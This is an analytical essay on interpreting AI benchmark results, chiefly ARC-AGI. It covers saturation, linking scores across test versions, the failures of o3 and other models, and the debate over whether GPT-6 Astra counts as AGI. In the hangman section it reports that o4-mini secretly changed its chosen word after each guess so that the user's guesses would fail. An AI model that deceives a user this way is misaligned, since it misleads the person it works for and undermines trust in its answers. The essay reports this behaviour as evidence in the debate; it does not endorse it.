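ARC Prize had also expected models to go through a stage where they could finish games but needed many more actions than people. It reports that leading models mostly skipped this stage and played about as efficiently as people once they understood a game. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Because the scoring rule heavily penalizes wasted actions, scores would have risen slowly through the low range if models had gone through the inefficient stage, but they rose steeply instead.

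Over the same period, the best value on Epoch's index rose at a roughly steady 14 to 16 points a year. The index is smoother because its benchmarks are at different stages. Some are too hard to show any change, others are nearly at their maximum scores, and a few have scores that are rising quickly. Ho and colleagues got a similar result with their 2025 data. The best models in that data gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, although the calculation used no release dates.

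The spacing on the index depends on the assumed S-curve, so an even line doesn't prove that ability grew evenly. But it does mean that ARC-AGI-3's jump between March and September can't be read as an equally large jump in general ability. Similarly, the more gradual rise on Humanity's Last Exam isn't evidence that AI in general was advancing gradually.

Two tests can even show change in opposite directions. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored far higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a large jump within weeks, but it scored about 2 points lower on ARC-AGI-2 and set no new record there.

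### How the choice of famous tests distorts the trend

The tests in the table are not a random sample, because benchmarks tend to become well known when current models fail them. Scores on such tests usually start near zero, so they can only stay the same or rise. A test on which models scored 60% and then 70% would get far less attention, although it might be a better measure.

Benchmark makers add to this effect when they choose tasks. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, tested candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. This makes the test harder, but it also removes questions that the models happened to get right and keeps those they happened to get wrong.

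Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering any candidate question correctly. The test's makers run it once and discard every question it gets right, so it scores zero on the rest. A second model of equal ability, whose correct answers are independent of the first model's, will score about 20% on the finished test. The leaderboard will show a 20-point rise even though AI has not improved. The real effect is probably smaller, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, but it inflates the first gains on any test built this way.

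New tests also tend to look harder than they are. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since nearly all available scores lie on the flat early part of the curve. Scores of 0.2% and 0.4% contain almost no information about where the steep part begins. A forecaster who extended ARC-AGI-3's trend line from the spring of 2026 would have expected models to keep failing for years.

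The other distortion comes from replacing solved tests with harder ones. In April 2025, o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. In July 2026, Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who follows only the newest version will therefore keep seeing low scores, however much AI has improved.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score as very high compared with other AI models and very low compared with people, and left open whether the result would last or become a footnote. The record was broken within weeks. ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4 and considering how to test for open-ended innovation and self-improvement in AI. If leading models score 2% when ARC-AGI-4 is released, the low score will mostly reflect the designers' success in finding something new that AI can't do.

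The opposite mistake is to measure progress by counting solved benchmarks. Steady progress can saturate three famous benchmarks in one year after saturating only one the year before, if the three are similarly difficult and their scores rise from low to high over a narrow range of capability. Ho and colleagues therefore warn against inferring an acceleration from several saturations in quick succession.

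### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks for language models and found high or very high saturation in 29. It calls a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level the test seems to allow. If the scores are that close but not near that level, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

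The saturation index measures how hard it is to tell a benchmark's best and fifth-best scores apart. It is e^(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the two scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 if the scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high.

The saturation index treats a test with *n* tasks as if it had only √*n*, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. For ARC-AGI-2, that means about 11 tasks instead of 120. The five models that OpenAI compared at Astra's launch scored between 89.2% and 95.0%, which gives an index of 0.77, or high saturation. Using all 120 tasks would reduce the index to 0.06, which counts as low.

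When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by using the full number of tasks instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five categories. The finding that some benchmarks are much more saturated than others is therefore fairly secure, but the count of 29 out of 60 is not. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so a test on which every leading model scores 10% could be among the 29.

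Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant, but in a model that considered many properties together, age and the number of tasks had the most consistent relationship with saturation. The relationship with the number of tasks is partly a result of the saturation formula, in which a larger test has a smaller standard error.

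Many young benchmarks were already saturated, so a forecaster who picks a new test today can't assume that it will still separate the best models in two years. Keeping a benchmark private may not help much either. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, though the sample contained only four private ones, too few to settle the matter.

Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI among the expert-written benchmarks that had not saturated despite long exposure. Leading models have since come close to the maximum score on all three versions. This doesn't necessarily mean the tests are flawed, because, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, a good test may saturate when models have mastered the task.

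### Moving from one version to the next

A test that saturates this fast needs a successor, and a record that spans both is useful only if someone has worked out how their scores correspond. This means running both tests on the same models, with the same harness and settings. Here are three invented models that have taken an old test and its replacement:

| Model | Old test | New test | Old logit | New logit | Difference |
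|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 10% | 0.85 | −2.20 | 3.04 |
| Q | 85% | 22% | 1.73 | −1.27 | 3.00 |
| R | 92% | 35% | 2.44 | −0.62 | 3.06 |

The difference is nearly the same for all three, so the new test is harder by about 3.03 logits. A fourth model takes only the new test and scores 60%, a logit of 0.41. Adding 3.03 gives 3.44 on the old scale, equivalent to a score of about 97%. This puts the fourth model one logit ahead of R, and a graph can show both on a single line. Joining many tests this way requires a fixed reference test. Ho and colleagues use WinoGrande, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

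The same calculation shows that scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 should not be plotted as a single line. The difference between a model's scores on the two tests is 5.0 logits for Sol, 3.1 for Opus 5 and 2.4 for Astra with the Standard harness. If we linked the tests through Opus 5, we would predict a score of 36% for Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but it scored 7.8%. The harness may explain some of the mismatch, since OpenAI tripled Sol's score on the public games by changing two settings. The tests also differ in kind. The ARC Prize leaderboard page describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a challenge to adapt to interactive environments.

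The timing of ARC-AGI-3's release also made it harder to link scores between versions. When it came out in March 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was already around 85%, and no leading model reached 1% on the new test. There was no model whose ability both tests could measure well. Benchmark makers can avoid this by releasing the successor earlier, or by including easier tasks that current models sometimes solve. They can also reuse some hidden tasks from the old version, as examination boards do. They can't wait many years to run the same models on both versions, because companies withdraw old models.

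If the differences vary as much as they do for the ARC tests, it is more honest to end one line and start another, with a visible break. Smaller revisions need a mark too. At ARC-AGI-3's launch, Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* listed Opus 4.6 at 0.25%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37%. After the foundation changed the scoring rule in April, its revised paper put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. The score doubled without a new model, an increase of 0.7 logits, which is more than Astra's gain over Sol on ARC-AGI-2.

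An unmarked change of index version can make progress appear to reverse. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Sol 59 points on its index, one fewer than Claude Fable 5. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the index with 58. Plotted on a single line, October's best model would appear weaker than July's second-best, because version 5 contains harder tests.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers decide at the design stage when to revise, expand or retire a benchmark. People who track a benchmark can set a similar rule. For example, they could stop counting a test as evidence about the pace of progress once its best score passes 90%, or once the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models is less than twice its standard error. ARC-AGI-2 had met both conditions by September 2026, with a gap of 5.8 points and a standard error of 3.5.

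The exact thresholds for replacing a test are a matter of judgement, but they need to be set in advance. Otherwise, someone who expects AI to stall could keep using a nearly saturated test, whose scores hardly move, and someone who expects rapid progress could switch to whichever new test's scores had just begun to rise steeply.

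## What a low score shows

Bouchard's claim that no AGI would fail ARC-AGI-2 supports a short argument about o3:

1. Any AGI would pass ARC-AGI-2 under the conditions in which o3 took it.
2. Under those conditions, o3 failed.
3. Therefore, o3 is not AGI.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if both premises are. A score of 3% fails any threshold mentioned in the discussion, which means the argument's success depends on whether an AGI would pass.

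### Why an AGI should pass

The best reason to think a low score shows a real weakness is that ordinary people tested by ARC Prize in San Diego solved most of the puzzles they tried, without having practised on them. The puzzles also require so little knowledge that a lack of it doesn't explain a low score.

Lack of practice is not a good excuse for a low score either, because these tests are meant to show how a system copes with problems it has not practised. OpenAI trained the preview version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, but it did not train the released version directly on ARC puzzles. This may partly explain why the released version did worse on ARC-AGI-1.

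The premise that any AGI would pass the benchmark is safer when the pass mark is lower. The average person scores about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, so a rule that any AGI must reach 60% would exclude many people, and nobody would say that they lack human-level general intelligence. It is much safer to assume that any AGI would score well above 3%, because few people who tried would score that low. The best model's score of 54% in January 2026 was below Bouchard's 60% pass mark, but this was hardly evidence against AGI, since many ordinary people would probably have failed too.

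A pass mark of 100%, the "human panel" score, would be even worse. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do.

Another problem is that ARC Prize looks for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Someone could also look for tasks that are easy for computers and hard for people, such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers in a second. Nearly everyone would fail, but nobody would conclude that people lack general intelligence. A defender of the premise can reply that "human-level" makes people the standard, so only failures at things people find easy should count. This reply works if an AGI must match people at everything they find easy. If an AGI only has to be about as versatile as a person, it could have a few odd weaknesses and still qualify.

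### Failing despite having the ability

A system can also fail a test of an ability it has. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (the underlying ability) from performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, although psychologists depend on it when they study infants and animals.

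Babies may know that things fall even though they drop their favourite toys. When researchers show them puppet shows, they stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they expected the floating object to fall. They may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee might fail to learn English only because its vocal tract can't produce the sounds, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. That failure is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their inability to speak is.

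Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model's failure always shows a missing ability. In one study they cite, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

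A model can also score low because it can't give its answer in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model with this problem on a test about mistaken beliefs. The probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still show that it has the relevant ability.

Testing conditions affect people's scores too. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on ARC-AGI-1, notes that its averages describe how internet workers typically perform at a particular rate of pay. Higher pay for correct answers or a tighter time limit might have changed those averages.

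However, someone who wants to defend a model could blame almost any failure on the conditions. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about puzzles in which a model sees one string of letters change and has to change another in the same way. Models did well with the normal alphabet but worse when researchers shuffled it. Critics took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which the models did badly without tools. People must track positions too, though they seem to find it easier. The two sides disagree about whether counting is a separate obstacle or part of the ability that the puzzle tests.

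We can expect an AGI to work around many obstacles, such as an awkward layout or an unclear instruction, that might stop a model that supposedly has just one skill. But even a perfect reasoner can't submit an answer after the time limit or solve a puzzle that has no solution.

### Seeing the grid or finding the rule

In January 2025, Chollet wrote on Bluesky that failing ARC-AGI-1 meant having almost no ability to solve problems in unfamiliar situations. Studies of how models read the test's grids suggest this claim was too strong.

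Models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, so two cells that touch vertically in the picture can be dozens of digits apart in the text. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, written just after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, shows that models did much worse on puzzles with larger grids. People's success on the same puzzles depended little on grid size.

The essay's author also doubled every row and column in puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved, which quadruples the number of cells but in most cases should leave the rule about as hard to find. Of 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved on the first try, it solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Some of the drop could be luck, since when the author retested o1-mini on the 57 puzzles ARC Prize had recorded it as solving, it solved only 39. At that rate, though, it should still have solved about 27 of the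 39 enlarged puzzles. The author didn't test people on the enlarged puzzles, but it is hard to see why the change would make them so much harder for a person.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format, each based on a basic concept such as "inside and outside". At medium effort, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when it received them as digits and 5.6% when it received them as images. People, who saw images, solved 73%. o3's two scores would support opposite conclusions about whether it was as good as people at these puzzles.

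Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state each puzzle's rule in words. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received the puzzles as images and could run Python code, it produced the correct grid for only 5.8% of them but gave the intended rule for 23.5%. Under the same conditions, o3 scored 29.2% on grids and 40.0% on rules. The models often got the size of the grid wrong. Judging the rules required some interpretation, but annotators who independently classified a sample agreed about 85% of the time. These models therefore found the rule considerably more often than their grid scores suggested.

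A colour-blind person might fail an ARC puzzle because two of the colours look the same, and we wouldn't conclude that they were bad at reasoning. Poor perception is a less convincing excuse for a supposed AGI. A person given only rows of digits could work around this by colouring in squares on graph paper. o3 could use Python to analyse an image, which raised its score from 5.6% to 29.2%, still far below the human score of 73%. Even if perception was the main problem, the model had not found an adequate way around it.

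Difficulty perceiving the grids also can't easily explain o3's 3% score on ARC-AGI-2. At medium effort, o3 solved 77% of ConceptARC and 53% of ARC-AGI-1 with the grids given as digits, so it could evidently read many grids in that format and write out correct answers. ARC-AGI-2's harder rules were probably the main reason for the low score, though its larger grids may have contributed.

### Answers that never arrived

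A benchmark score can depend heavily on how unfinished answers are counted. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 at high effort returned answers to only 37 of the 100 semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-1, and that 82% of those answers were correct. If the missing answers are counted as wrong, its score falls to about 30%. o3 scored 53% at medium effort, so the high-effort result looks much worse if missing answers are counted as wrong and much better if they are left out.

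The 82% is probably too high, because the answers that came back sooner were more often correct and the missing tasks tended to be harder. The 30% is probably too low, because o3 might have solved some of the remaining tasks with more time.

On ARC-AGI-2, o3 at high effort returned answers to 15 of the 120 tasks. ARC Prize reports 6% accuracy on these, which is about one correct answer. The score is low whether the missing answers are excluded or counted as wrong. Time-outs prevented a proper measurement, but they give little reason to think that o3 would have passed with more time.

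### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a paper that drew conclusions from models' failures and attracted several replies. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 discs need 255 moves and 10 discs need 1,023.

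The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Around that point they began to produce less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or for a puzzle with checkers didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

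Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blames much of the failure on the test. (Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.) In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, the solver must get several pairs of people across a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but the models still scored zero for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.

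Lawsen also argued that models shortened their answers to the Tower of Hanoi because the full list of moves was long. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, several models did very well. Lawsen acknowledged that there were too few trials for a firm result.

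Lawsen's reply doesn't explain why most models had already failed at 8 or 9 discs, where a complete list of moves takes only a few thousand tokens. By Lawsen's own estimate of about 10 tokens per move, even the list for 12 discs would fit within the 64,000 tokens that most of the models could use. Writing the program is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models could have recalled the answer.

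River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs, so those scores are invalid. But the three-pair version can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that too. It typically made only about four valid moves in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training. If they are right, the failure shows that the models depended heavily on familiarity with the puzzle.

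A small, steady error rate can also make scores collapse suddenly. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete a 10-disc solution without a mistake about 36% of the time, but a 12-disc solution, which takes 4,095 moves, less than 2% of the time. Few people could write out thousands of moves without a mistake either. But a steady error rate doesn't explain all the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with 10 discs but made its first mistake before the 50th move with 12.

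The Apple study therefore supports the narrow conclusion that several models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out long solutions to these puzzles. It doesn't establish that they couldn't reason, and it is even weaker evidence about later models.

### Two users, two results at hangman

Bouchard's other example of failure, o4-mini's attempts at hangman, is harder to judge because Ben West got the opposite result. In Bouchard's games, the model chose the word and Bouchard guessed. In the second, he tried A, E, I, O, U and Y, and the model answered that its word contained none of them, though the word turned out to be "schmaltziness".

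West tried this version, including Bouchard's original prompt, and it worked again. But when West asked for a harder word and a vaguer clue, as Bouchard had done in the second game, the model's visible reasoning showed that it was making up a new word after each guess so that the guess would be wrong. West concluded that o4-mini knew how to play but was trying too hard to win. Bouchard was not convinced. In the first game, Bouchard had asked only for a vague hint or a category, and a model inventing words afterwards could at least have chosen one that fitted its earlier answers.

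Neither of them tested another possible explanation. A person playing hangman can write the secret word on paper. If the chat program discards a model's private reasoning after each reply, the model has nowhere to store the secret word, and its replies are likely to contradict each other. That would be a fault of the harness, much like the missing memory that lowered Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Part of the disagreement was about what it means to be able to do something. Bouchard pointed out that it could mean anything from succeeding once to succeeding every time. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites an intermediate definition by Harding and Sharadin, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under appropriate conditions when it "tries". By this definition, neither West's successes nor Bouchard's two failures prove whether o4-mini could play hangman. A model that plays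 correctly half the time will fail two games in a row one time in four.

### How much a failure should change our minds

We can use Bayes' rule to see how much these alternative explanations matter. Suppose we give a system a 20% chance of being AGI before it takes a test, and suppose that a system that is not AGI fails 90% of the time. If *q* is the chance that an AGI would fail under the same conditions, then the chance that the system is AGI after it fails is

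0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8 × 0.9).

If 200 of 1,000 such systems are AGI and an AGI has a 10% chance of failing, 20 of the 200 fail, along with 720 of the other 800. So 20 of the 740 systems that fail are AGI, or about 3%. The table shows how the result depends on *q*.

| Chance that an AGI would fail | Chance that the system is AGI after failing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | about 3% |
| 50% | about 12% |
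| 90% | 20% |

All these numbers are illustrative, and the 20% is not an estimate for o3 or any other model. In the first row, an AGI never fails, which is Bouchard's claim taken literally. In the last row, an AGI is as likely to fail as any other system, so a failure is no evidence of whether the system is an AGI.

A badly designed test can therefore turn strong evidence into weak evidence, even if its questions are excellent. Repeating the test doesn't necessarily help. In the 50% case, two failures with unrelated causes would lower the chance of AGI to about 7%. But if the same unsuitable input format caused both failures, the second would barely change the estimate.

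An AGI seems unlikely to have done as badly as o3 did on ARC-AGI-2. o3 had coped with easier puzzles in the same format, and it scored far below ordinary people. If AGI requires solving unfamiliar puzzles at roughly a human level, Bouchard was right to reject Cowen's declaration, though the score is strong evidence against it rather than proof.

### From "not AGI" to "not soon"

People often conclude from a single low score that the system lacks a certain skill, that it is not AGI, and that AGI is a long way off. The score may be good evidence that the system lacks the skill, if the test conditions were fair. To conclude that the system is not AGI, we also have to assume that any AGI would have the skill. We can't infer from either conclusion how far off AGI is, because that depends on how fast AI is improving.

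We can't estimate the rate of improvement from scores near zero. Suppose the best model solves one of 120 puzzles one year and four the next. Solving the rest will take almost 39 more years if the best model gains three puzzles every year, but about two and a half if its total quadruples every year. Both forecasts fit both scores exactly. The rise from one to four may also be luck, which is why Chollet and colleagues advised against interpreting scores below 5%.

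Bouchard was fairly careful in admitting to having no idea how long AI would take to solve ARC-AGI-2. But the post treated slow progress on such tasks as evidence against AGI soon, and it predicted that models would probably be only "somewhat" better in two years. Bouchard saw no reason to expect progress fast enough to get from o3 to AGI within five years.

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was much faster than the post had led readers to expect. The best score passed the average human score about nine months later and reached 95% in September 2026. Even the forecast of solved puzzles quadrupling every year would have been too slow.

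This removes one of Bouchard's reasons for doubting that AGI will arrive within five years of the post. It doesn't show that AGI will arrive by then, since solving ARC-AGI-2 doesn't make a system AGI. Bouchard also suspected that the deadline for at least one prominent AGI prediction would pass before AI solved the test, but that is hard to check because the post doesn't specify which predictions.

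In 2025, after AI reasoning systems from every major lab had failed ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize drew a similarly strong conclusion, writing that it could "very confidently say: we still need new ideas for AGI". The failures showed that the existing systems lacked something, but not whether developers could supply it by improving methods they already had. Scores later rose, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from new ideas, because the companies don't disclose everything they changed.

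Research on image recognition provides an earlier reason to be wary of this kind of inference, because the failure of several networks was not enough to establish a limit on the whole type. Firestone describes a study in which nine neural networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. The researchers attributed this to a fundamental limit of feedforward networks, in which information passes in only one direction, and Firestone agreed that the difference from people was deep. Soon afterwards, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that, contrary to earlier suggestions, feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks.

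### The sceptic's best remaining position

Both leaderboards that Bouchard recommended now have scores close to 100%, so neither still shows a large gap between people and the best models. A sceptic can argue more generally that as long as someone can write new tasks that ordinary people find easy and the best models can't do, the models lack something that people have. If AGI means matching people at everything they find easy, the models are then not AGI.

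This position is good because it doesn't depend on any particular test. A company may train its models on coloured grids or small computer games until they score perfectly, but it can't prepare them separately for every task that a person could learn in a few minutes. If models keep failing each new kind of task until developers train them on something similar, the sceptic has good evidence that they still don't learn as people do.

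The sceptic has to produce the tasks, though, not just predict that they will turn up, and test people and models on them under comparable conditions. The gap might also be very small. If designers write 200 tasks that most people can do and the best model fails 120 of them, the model clearly has a serious weakness. But if they write 12,000 such tasks and the model fails only 1%, they could still collect those 120 failures into a benchmark on which the model would score zero.

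The published score would be the same in both cases. To judge the size of the gap between people and models, readers need to know how many candidate tasks the designers tried and how many they discarded because a model had solved them. If tasks that people can do and models can't become steadily harder to find, the gap is narrowing, even if scores on each new benchmark start near zero.

### Checks to make before citing a failure

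Anyone who wants to use a low score as evidence against a system should check the following:

- **The pass mark.** Find out what score counts as failing, and how many ordinary people would fall below it under the same rules.
- **The tasks.** Make sure that every task has a solution, and that someone has found it using only the information the model received.
- **Missing answers.** Count the time-outs, empty replies and answers that reached a length limit. Calculate the score with and without them, and consider whether the missing tasks were harder than the rest.
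- **The format.** See whether the model can solve easier tasks in the same format. If it can't, the format may be the problem.
- **The setup.** Check whether the score rises a lot with a clearer prompt, a different input format, tools, more room for the answer or a memory of earlier steps.
- **The wrong answers.** Read some of them. A model that states the right rule and draws the grid badly has a different weakness from one that never finds the rule.
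- **The number of attempts.** Look for several runs, and for prompts that other people can repeat. Two bad games of hangman are not enough.
- **The date.** A 3% from April 2025 is not evidence about the best models of late 2026.
- **The conclusion.** Say whether the failure is supposed to show a missing skill, the absence of AGI or slow progress. For slow progress, give a series of scores from a test that was neither too easy nor too hard for the models at the time.

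## What a high score shows

Bouchard's second claim was that a system could solve ARC-AGI-2 without being AGI. People who treat a high score as a sign of AGI usually reason that if a person needs general intelligence to do the task, a machine does too. Researchers once reasoned this way about chess and later about a test built from ambiguous pronouns, and were wrong both times.

### Chess and the pronoun test

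People who saw chess as a test of general intelligence thought a good player had to plan and learn. Deep Blue won by searching through possible moves, and it could not learn anything else. If the organisers had changed how the knight moves, a human player would have adapted within minutes, but IBM's engineers would have had to alter the machine.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque tried to rule out shortcuts when he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test than Alan Turing's, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. A typical sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The machine has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer but not the grammar. People get nearly all such questions right, apparently by using what they know about objects and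 containers.

Levesque excluded sentences that a program could solve too easily. He ruled out one about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant, and one about a racecar that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. The test used one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" would be right only half the time.

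The test looked very hard for years, and in a 2016 competition no program did much better than chance. In May 2019 a system got 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another reached 90.1%. The successful systems were large language models trained first on huge amounts of text and then on problems of this kind.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded that solving the challenge's sentences is no substitute for commonsense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence". They had good reason to hope otherwise, since Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern had helped create the challenge and Vid Kocijan had built the first system that did much better than chance.

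They wrongly assumed that a system able to reason with the knowledge in these sentences would also know much more and could keep learning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Other researchers suggested making systems explain their answers, but the test only required them to choose between two nouns. Levesque's ban on simple word associations may not have helped much either, because a language model can pick up far subtler patterns.

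ARC-AGI was meant to resist such methods by giving every task its own rule, but the ARC-AGI-2 competition has since produced similar evidence. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners, reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% using open-source AI and no internet connection. Four teams passed the grand prize's 85% mark, which no team had reached before. Nobody presents these purpose-built puzzle solvers as AGI. Simon Frieder, who worked with Chen, says what matters for AGI is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many tasks it can solve after training. Bouchard's second claim therefore holds for ARC-AGI-2 at a pass mark of either 60% or 85%.

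### The dispute over Astra

ARC-AGI-3 was harder to dismiss, and GPT-6 Astra's results on it started an argument about whether AGI had arrived. At the launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date AGI to about that time, and that "it might be about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide. Information Age reports that, as well as the games, he stressed how quickly Astra could fill in forms and work through spreadsheets on a user's computer.

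Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. A financial incentive is a good reason to check Huang's claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

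Two findings count in Astra's favour. With the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, and Live Science puts the average reduction at 51.7% per level. ARC Prize also found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves.

These rules are better evidence than the score alone, because the weakness of Deep Blue and the pronoun solvers lay in their methods. A player who has worked out a game's rules can predict the result of a move that nobody has tried, which a table of memorised moves can't do. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, gleem quotes Marcus himself as writing that reports suggested "a genuine advance". Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated.

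He still rejected the AGI label. Before Astra's release, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Astra's rule-based models partly address this objection because they suggest that Astra did more than exploit a quirk of the test, but they don't show that it would be as flexible elsewhere.

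ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its main reason was that the games are closed and deterministic. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a fixed goal. Compact rules work very well under these conditions. They would work less well in a negotiation, where the same offer may please one person and offend another, and the parties may change their minds about what they want.

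The foundation's definition of AGI also covers every skill that a person can learn, and games with coloured grids test only a small part of that range. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but not many other parts of AGI. He confidently predicted that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but he named no such task.

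Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to support the claim. If OpenAI means systems that are "generally smarter than humans", she asked, which humans does it mean, and smarter at what? This is a fair criticism of Brockman, but it also weakens any confident statement that Astra is not AGI, because nobody can establish that without a stable definition either.

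Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it can act largely on its own and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. By that standard, even a perfect score on a set of games is weak evidence of AGI. Results on a broad range of paid work would be far more relevant, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI's launch announcement included no score on GDPval, the company's own test of such work.

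### Whether the critics moved the hurdle

People who believe AGI has arrived often complain that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. The research and advisory firm Forrester makes this complaint about Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. According to the firm, he helped write one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence.

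Forrester judged Astra by criteria it had published in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Publishing them in advance was the right way to avoid changing the standard later, but the standard was low. To reach the first stage, "competent AGI", a system only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is too narrow to fit the usual meaning of "general". Forrester said that Astra only just met the standard for learning, because it lost what it had learned at the end of each run, and that collaboration was its weakest point.

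ARC Prize can reply that it never changed its own standard. It says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". When o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, Bouchard likewise denied that solving that test would show AGI. Anyone who says beforehand that passing a test is necessary but not sufficient for AGI can consistently accept that a machine has passed and deny that it is AGI.

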